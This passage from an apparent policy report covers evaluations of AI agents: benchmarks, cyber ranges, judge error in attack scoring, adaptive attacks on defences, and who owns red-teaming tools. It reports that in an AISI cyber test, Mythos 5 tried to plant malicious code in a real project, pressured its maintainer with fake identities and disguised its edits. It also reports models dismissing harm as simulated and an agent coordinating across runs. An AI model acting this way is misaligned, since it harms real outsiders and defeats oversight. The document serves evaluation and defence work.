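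The tools in AgentHarm are safe because they have no lasting effects, but they can only handle inputs their authors foresaw. In the passport task, the search tool returns its prepared results if the query contains the word "passport" and otherwise reports that it found nothing. An agent that used a different word could fail for reasons unrelated to its safeguards or skill. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that such tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, and call the results proxies for harm.

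ToolEmu avoids this problem by using a language model to generate a plausible reply to any action the agent tries. It can therefore cover 330 tools in 36 toolkits without each one having to be programmed. ToolEmu is designed to find accidents, in which a well-meaning user gives unclear instructions and the agent does something harmful. It is less well suited to testing prompt injection because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, an injection that works on the agent might also work on the model that imitates the tools or the one that grades the result.

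The original scores are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, the best agents solved less than 66 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack, and attacks on them succeeded less than 25 percent of the time. On InjecAgent, an agent based on GPT-4 obeyed 24 percent of the attacks, or 47 percent when they included a stock instruction to ignore its previous instructions. Newer models do better on some tests of this kind, as Claude Opus 5 did in its browser tests.

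Researchers still use the environments themselves. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four AgentDojo settings. Good scores on AgentDojo should be interpreted carefully, though, because its standard attack is a published template. Even in 2024, choosing the best of four wordings for each test raised the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer and harder environment with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't pass by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

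### When the model is the attacker

In the tests so far, the agent is either attacked or asked to help a malicious user. Testers often use *capture-the-flag* tasks, borrowed from hacking competitions, to measure whether a model could carry out a cyber-attack itself. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, behind a security weakness, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to read it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. Cybench, a public set from 2024, contains 40 such tasks from four competitions and measures their difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed.

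A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the attacker must break into one machine, find the way to the next and continue until it controls the target. Testers can count the steps completed, so a model that gets halfway scores higher than one that fails at the start.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarizes AISI's results, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

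Those figures are from spring 2026 and probably understate what the leading models can do now. GPT-5.5 finished one of AISI's simulated attacks soon afterwards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. Kimi K3, which AISI tested with its American counterpart, trailed the leading closed US models.

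These tests carry a risk that the banking example doesn't. The tester gives the model attack tools, switches off its safeguards and tells it to break in, so the model could attack real systems if any part of the simulation is connected to them.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber range challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

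In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

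The actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through an anonymity network. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

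The sandbox was open to the internet by design, so no model broke out of it. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Errors in the task prompt also led some agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope. These errors can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had all the instructions they needed.

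Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference it would have made to tell Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or saying this. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while a simulator with no internet access imitated its tools.

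With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it about the situation separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs. A clear prohibition helped far more than facts did, but a 12 percent failure rate is too high for a test that relies on the model obeying. The prohibition might have worked better in the original instructions, where an operator would normally put it.

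Järviniemi and colleagues call this behaviour "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often cited the project's configuration file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details that could settle this.

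### What a shared environment must isolate

AISI (2026) concluded in its October follow-up that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That makes containment part of the test's design, along with the tasks and the scoring.

The most obvious way to isolate a test is to cut off its internet access. An agent that needs to download tools can get them from a local copy, and one that needs a website can use an imitation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident but no longer is. The institute now requires a justification for each use and is building finer controls for its ranges.

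Testers also have to isolate the runs from one another. During the July test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Besides being a security problem, this can distort the results. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, but if some runs influenced others, that figure is a poor estimate of how often an isolated agent would do so.

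The testers' own systems also need protection. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for whether agents can break out of the software containers that testers often use as sandboxes. Sandboxes can also leak information to the agents inside them. The following month, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

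An environment can also fail because someone connects it incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. One case happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

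The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four cases. Governments that want to share test environments face a similar risk, since a mistake in a shared package could affect every institute that runs it. A package would be safer if it blocked the network by default and did not start when it detected a connection, so that safety didn't depend on each institute's local settings.

Monitoring is the backup when isolation fails. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on that summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action while a test is running.

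### Models that recognise a simulation

Isolating a test more fully from real systems usually means simulating more of its environment, and models may detect that the environment is fake. This can bias the result in either direction. If a model infers that the people in the test are simulated, it may attack because nobody will get hurt, and the test then overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model that suspects its own conduct is being tested may behave unusually well.

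Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems when they tested whether other models would do what Mythos 5 had done. They created 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a permitted target, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. As in ToolEmu, a language model simulated the environment's responses.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
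|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
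| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two zeros probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so it might have gone further in an easier scenario. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, which looks better. But the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs.

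GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent result may not predict what it would do on the real internet, because it usually identified its tool results as fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the July replays because they couldn't trust the results.

A model's claim to be in a simulation is a poor reason to dismiss its bad behaviour, because models often make that claim when it's false. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it cited the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was synthetic in 12 percent of its answers, although the year really was 2026. In 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model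 says nothing is real. That seems right, since the people Mythos 5 targeted in July were real, although it had called them simulated.

Publishing an environment could make it easier for models to recognise, because its tasks may end up in later models' training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues put a unique marker in AgentHarm's files so that developers can filter them out, and they keep 30 percent of the tasks private. They run the private tasks only on a service that doesn't share the text with the model's developer. Countries that share an environment could hold back some tasks in the same way. This would help less if the private tasks used the published tools, because a model can learn to recognise a tool's outputs as well as a task's wording.

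## How attack results are scored and compared

A model that recognises that it is being tested can distort the result. Even when a model behaves exactly as it would in real use, two laboratories can report very different attack success rates for it.

In the simplest case, the attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates instead count goals, such as getting the model to write a phishing email. A goal often counts as met if any attempt succeeds, and researchers allow very different numbers of attempts.

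One of their examples is a paper that compared a new jailbreak method with GCG, a well-known gradient-based search, on Llama 2 13B. It reported success rates of 89 percent for the new method and 31 percent for GCG. The researchers generated one reply per goal for GCG. For their own method, they generated 392, had a scoring model pick the most promising one and sent that to the judge. The new method may be better, but we can't tell from success rates measured so differently.

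Laboratories can also choose different objectives. Another comparison used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Models complied with 31 to 52 percent of the prompts without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities and found only one that a model could not answer without clearly breaking OpenAI's policy. A laboratory that uses such prompts will report a high attack success rate for almost any model.

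The success rate also varies with the definition of success. In Dreadnode's test, it was 85 or 59.5 percent depending on the threshold. The target's settings affect the rate as well, including its standing instructions, its filters and the length of its replies.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

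1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an attack succeeds on 2 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 2 percent and 87 percent for the same model and attack, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within 100 attempts.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, partly because some goals are harder than others. An average success rate of 2 percent could mean that attacks succeed 4 percent of the time on half the goals and never on the rest. A hundred attempts at each goal would then achieve about 49 percent of the goals. If instead attacks always succeed on 2 percent of the goals and never on the others, the rate stays at 2 percent however many attempts the tester makes. Attackers also learn from refusals, so later attempts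 can be more likely to succeed. A laboratory therefore can't use the formula to convert a one-attempt rate into a hundred-attempt rate, and has to make the attempts and record each one.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition matters by sending 100 prompts to Llama 2 at different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words). The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it also gave some prompts that otherwise failed a small chance, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

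In one test, researchers sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the 7B version of Llama 2 at high temperature. With 50 tries each, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack should at least do better than repeating a plain request 50 times.

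### What 150 tasks can show

Suppose attacks succeed on 15 of 150 tasks, or 10 percent. A common way to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval starts by adding two successes and two failures, which gives 17 out of 154, or about 11 percent. The standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 154), or about 2.5 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 11 percent, from about 6 to 16 percent.

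If a second laboratory measures 15 percent on 150 other tasks, the difference could easily be chance. Running each task ten times would provide less information than running 1,500 different tasks, because all ten runs share the same task's difficulty. It helps more if both laboratories use the same tasks, since they can then compare results task by task.

### When the judge is wrong

The interval above assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the true success rate is 10 percent, and the judge detects 90 percent of the successes but misreads 5 percent of the failures as successes. The observed rate is then

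```
0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135
```

or 13.5 percent. To correct it, call the true rate *t*, the observed rate *r*, the share of successes detected *d* and the share of failures misread *f*. Then

```
r = d × t + f × (1 − t)
r − f = t × (d − f)
t = (r − f) / (d − f)
```

With the numbers above, *t* = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for judge models.

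To estimate *d* and *f*, people have to label a sample of replies, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both the test and the labelled sample. If people label 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge gives a success rate of 13.5 percent on 150 tasks, the interval for the true rate is about 2 to 18 percent, compared with the 6 to 16 percent for a perfect judge.

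Some researchers instead multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. In the example, precision is two-thirds, so the result is 9 percent. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common success is, so a value measured in one test may not apply to another.

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 replies, which people had already labelled. The published precision and recall figures imply these success rates:

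| Scorer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted to judge | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to judge | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted to judge | 3% |

The three prompted judges are small models and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a leading model would probably do better. When Gao put a polite refusal in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful reply, the judges reversed between 39 and 88 percent of their correct "harmful" verdicts. The classifier almost never reversed its verdict, but a gradient-based attack that used its published weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

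Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each model succeed half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. Its errors are mostly missed successes on one model and mostly false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46 percent and 60 percent.

Applying the same correction to both models can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a shared correction that reversed the order of two models on biology questions, with high apparent confidence. For one of the judges, *d* − *f* was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by this number, so small errors become large when it is close to zero. Fiedler studied exam questions, but the algebra is the same for attacks, so people should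 label replies from every model in a comparison.

Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts, so a failed attack can be counted as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 99.4 percent of the time. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before a correction for precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

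Their main result is that judges do little better than chance on replies to adversarial prompts. People labelled 6,642 replies, but only ones that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score, and probably explains much of the gap between the HarmBench classifier's 90 percent accuracy in Gao's test and its accuracy in theirs, which was as low as 45 percent in one part. The near-chance result is best read as a warning about difficult cases. Using a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some goals the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

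### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote *HarmBench* to make attack results comparable. They found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, and showed that under the simple text-matching scorers then in use, reply length alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percent.

HarmBench standardised most of the choices involved in scoring attacks. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images, split into 100 for development and 410 for the final test. The target model writes up to 512 tokens and always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same reply. A published classifier scores most of the replies, and anyone can rerun it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed judge. An attack succeeds if the reply is a clear attempt to do what was asked, even if, for example, the code in it doesn't work. This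 separates a model's compliance with harmful requests from its skill.

These rules let Mazeika and colleagues compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. No attack worked on every model, and no model resisted every attack. Within a model family, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones.

Later work found problems with several of these choices. Gao's figures imply that the classifier mistakes about 16 percent of harmless replies for harmful ones. At that error rate, if an attack's true success rate were 10 percent, the measured rate would be about 24 percent. Generating one predictable reply makes a test repeatable, but doesn't show what happens when an attacker asks 50 times. Counting failed attempts at harm as successes can also overstate the danger. Gao cites StrongREJECT, a 2024 study that found many reported jailbreaks "empty" because the model stopped refusing but gave little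 useful content.

HarmBench is useful for comparing attacks under the same conditions, but its scores are a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows whether it stops those attacks, but a real attacker will try to work around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, automated rewriting and human attackers, choosing the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

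One of the 12 was Meta SecAlign, which the email contest's attacks beat 32 percent of the time. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time. In the same environment, an automated search that adjusted its attacks to the model's responses succeeded 96 percent of the time. Against two defences that rely on careful prompting, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent.

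Attacks also succeeded more often when the search for them used knowledge of the defence. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether the model repeats the same suspicious actions. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of this method and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent and the participants succeeded in all of them. The participants' result counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, so it is a poor measure of how often a typical attacker would succeed. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that these defences can be broken, but not how much computing power an attacker would need. They acknowledge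 that filters can still stop less sophisticated attackers.

### How public tests wear out

Test items can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The model may then refuse a harmful request because it has learned that wording, but comply when the same request is worded differently. The attack success rate then falls even though the model is hardly any safer.

A test can also become less reliable without contamination. If a team tries many versions of a defence and keeps whichever blocks the most attacks in a public set, the defence becomes specialised to that set. RPO, another of the 12 defences, uses a protective prompt that its developers found using existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues then trained a model to attack RPO, and it succeeded 98 percent of the time. They warn that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest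 to break with new attacks.

HarmBench forbids developers from tuning on its test behaviours or on close copies of them, but outsiders usually can't check whether a company has complied. Testers can look for signs of tuning by writing new behaviours of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the results. If attacks succeed much more often on the new behaviours, the model's familiarity with the old ones probably explains much of its earlier score. Testers can also keep some behaviours private, though this makes the benchmark less open.

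### What red teamers are told to look for

The instructions given to red teamers also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways their instructions differ. Some instructions simply tell people to make the AI behave badly, while others are hundreds of words long and define each type of harm.

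To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises, including one by AISI. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR, which rewrites a message after each refusal. The researchers used the attacks on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 gave usable results. The attacker model, attack method and judge stayed the same throughout.

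| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad type of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower type | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages for detail combine opposite patterns for different types of harm. Of the levels of detail, the most specific instructions succeeded most often for psychological harm (22.7 percent) but least often for physical harm (12.5 percent). On GLM-5.2, the largest target, success on physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with broad instructions to 5.3 percent with the most specific ones, probably because explicit requests for serious harm triggered its safeguards.

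In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. The kind of harm tested therefore mattered almost as much as which of these models was the target. The main patterns also appeared when a leading proprietary model wrote the attacks, and when it was the target.

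The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. The researchers varied the type of harm and the level of detail themselves, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts they came from. Those texts differ in other ways that could explain the gap. The study also used a single judge and no human red teamers, who might respond differently. Even so, a team that gives its testers examples may find more failures than a team that gives them definitions, and this could be mistaken for a difference between models.

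### A record that another country can use

To reproduce a result, a second laboratory needs more than the name of the model and the final percentage. The minimum record follows from the problems above:

| What to record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget |
| Target | Exact version, date, standing instructions, filters, tools, temperature and reply length |
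| Tasks | The exact set and version, and any exclusions |
| Attacks | Code version, settings, random seeds and the instructions given to people or attacker models |
| Attempts | The number per goal, the stopping rule and the result of each attempt, including failures |
| Judge | Version, prompt, threshold and error rates for each target on human-labelled replies |
| Calculation | How attempts become a rate, any correction and the confidence interval |

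Saving a record of each attempt is particularly important. If a laboratory saves only the final success rate, nobody can later work out what the rate would have been with fewer attempts or a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

Feffer and colleagues set a good example of how to report tests. Their supplementary material includes the 45 sets of instructions, the test software, and the analysis scripts, and they list each model's settings. They don't publish the raw attacks and replies, which contain dangerous material, but will share them with researchers and safety teams on request. They suggest that testers who can't publish their instructions describe them along the 13 dimensions.

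A test on a closed model is harder to reproduce because the company may update or withdraw the model. This is one reason Schwinn and colleagues used only open-weight models. If the model is no longer available, the second country can't repeat the attacks, but it can still score the saved replies with its own judge and check the calculation.

Passing an attack test doesn't show that a system is safe, even if the result is perfectly reproducible. According to CSET (2025), red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none. Each result also applies only to one version of a system under particular conditions. CSET suggests also testing a version without safeguards. If attacks fail on that version too, the original system may have passed because the attacks were weak or the model couldn't do the task, so the pass is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

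If a system blocks all 150 attacks in a published set, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, even if the set were a random sample of the attacks the system will face. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they can read the published set and try something else.

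## Who builds, owns and maintains the shared tools

An institute can check the result of another country's test if it has a full record of that test. To repeat the test, it needs code, attack data, scoring rules, computing power, access to the target, and people who know the language or subject. Code, data and rules cost almost nothing to copy. But the institute has to pay for computing power each time it runs the test, get permission to access the target, and find people with the right skills, such as security testers who speak Khmer.

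### What countries can share

Code is the easiest thing to share. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, the institute's Inspect framework connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. (Moonshot AI is unrelated to Singapore's Project Moonshot.) An institute anywhere can therefore test American and Chinese models with the same software.

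Attack data is easy to copy, but it becomes less useful for testing as it spreads, so some owners keep it private. One public competition produced a set of 4,700 attack prompts, and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that the organisers planned to use it for a private leaderboard. When a set is private, other institutes have to trust the holder or ask for a copy.

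An institute can copy a scoring rule in seconds, but it needs human labellers to measure how often a judge model applies the rule incorrectly. If it wants 200 human-labelled replies for each model in each language, five models in ten languages would require 10,000 labels, and few people can label Lao-language replies about cyber-attacks.

Training an attacker model takes far more computing power than running a quick scan. A richer country can run a test for a poorer one, but it will then see the attacks and the results.

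Anyone can download an open-weight model, but testing a closed one before its release, or without its safeguards, requires the developer's consent. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, publication and disputes. None of the four is a government body, and a country would need the developer's consent, as well as the right software, to join such a scheme.

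People are probably the scarcest resource. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) observe that most people who can run expert tests at scale work for the AI laboratories.

### Who decides and who pays

Four arrangements for sharing these resources are in use:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Who fixes faults | What the owner can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
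| A government institute publishes a tool (Inspect) | The institute | Taxpayers | Its staff and outside contributors | Staff time and future versions |
| A foundation holds a project (Moonshot, Open Secure AI Alliance) | The foundation and its members | Members or a government | Whoever lends engineers | Hosting, staff and funding |
| A company owns an open project (garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo) | The company | The company, sometimes from paid editions | Its engineers and outside contributors | Future versions and anything on its servers |
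| An organiser brings testers together (Singapore's challenge, EXTRA, Gray Swan's Arena) | The organiser | A government, company or sponsor | The developer of the tested system | Prizes, grants and access to models |

An owner can't take back code it has already published under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. But users can still lose everything else the owner provides, including fixes, new attacks and hosted services.

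### Government institutes

Inspect is the clearest example of a government tool that others can adopt. Britain pays for it and decides what goes into it, and the institute doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a company to favour a particular model. The institute also actively maintains Inspect. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists release 0.3.288 on 7 November, 17 version numbers after the late September release. Other countries can use Inspect for free, but each has to agree with its partners on which version to use.

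Adopters have no say in what the institute does next, and governments change their priorities. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its remit toward national security and American competitiveness. CAISI has continued to test models, including their cyber skills, but a foreign institute that had planned around the old remit would have had no say in the change.

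AISI has also released only some of the software behind its evaluations, so a country that adopts Inspect can build tests like Britain's but may not be able to run the same ones.

### Foundations

A foundation can give several companies or governments a say in a project. In 2023 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops open testing tools with companies and hosts Project Moonshot. The foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, so companies can contribute and advise, but a government agency remains in charge. For another government, adopting Moonshot is therefore similar to adopting Inspect.

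NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with a large group of technology companies, and it had more than 120 members about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance aims to develop and share open tools for protecting AI systems, including models, agents and the software around them. In September it moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects that competing companies share. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found the original arrangement "a little troubling" because one company largely directed the group. He expects companies to contribute code and research more readily now.

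The move addresses the worry that NVIDIA could run the alliance in its own interest, but it doesn't make the alliance neutral on every question. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that open models are essential to security and spread competition to chips and applications. NVIDIA sells the chips that run those models. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to join. If so, the alliance can write tools for testing the two companies' models but is poorly placed to arrange access to those models.

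The alliance's most distinctive plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal still open for comment. Organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses, and SAFE would warn those affected and develop shared protections against recurring failures. A report on AISI's July incident, for example, might have prompted other institutes to check whether their own cyber tests had open internet access. The alliance invites governments to join, but they may hesitate to send confidential reports to a body whose members include the companies they test.

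### Company-owned tools

Companies own the best-known attack tools. NVIDIA owns garak, Microsoft owns PyRIT, and in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a company founded in 2024 with 23 staff. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 of them every month. They promised that it would remain open source and continue to support many companies' models.

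All three owners develop models or sell products that use them, so each has an interest in the results its tool produces. The conflict of interest is greatest at OpenAI, because people use Promptfoo to compare its models with competitors' models. An owner could gain an advantage without falsifying results, either by adding attacks that work on its own models later than attacks that work on others, or by choosing a default judge that is lenient towards its own models' style.

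There is little evidence that this has happened. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, a piece of investor research, predicts that some large customers will prefer a neutral supplier, but it describes the problem as one of trust and notes that Promptfoo still works with all the main providers. An institute could check for bias with fairly little effort by rescoring a sample of saved replies with a different judge and running a few attacks from another tool.

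The usual reply to the conflict-of-interest worry is that an open licence lets anyone *fork* the project (copy the code and develop it separately). Promptfoo's MIT licence allows this, so if OpenAI weakened the tool, users could continue from the last good version. That possibility gives OpenAI a reason not to weaken it.

But the fork would lack some of the most useful parts. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, many of its attacks run only on the company's servers. These include the modules for harmful content, bias and indirect prompt injection, and several of the multi-turn and search-based attacks. Anyone who forked Promptfoo would get the software that runs the tests, but would have to rebuild or replace these attacks. They would also need engineers to keep up with a tool that has gone through hundreds of versions.

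The hosted parts also raise confidentiality concerns. If the tester hasn't set up an OpenAI key or login, Promptfoo sends the application's purpose, the attack prompts and the target's replies to its own servers to generate and grade tests. If the tester supplies an OpenAI key, this work goes through the tester's OpenAI account instead. A company testing an unreleased rival to ChatGPT would want to avoid both. Testers can use another provider or a local model for the parts that support it, but Promptfoo warns that turning off remote generation in its settings doesn't guarantee isolation from the network. Running the full set of attacks in complete isolation requires the paid enterprise edition.

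The fork argument therefore works well for garak or PyRIT when testers run them locally with a judge of their choice, but much less well for a tool that depends on its owner's servers. A government choosing a tool should check which functions still work offline.

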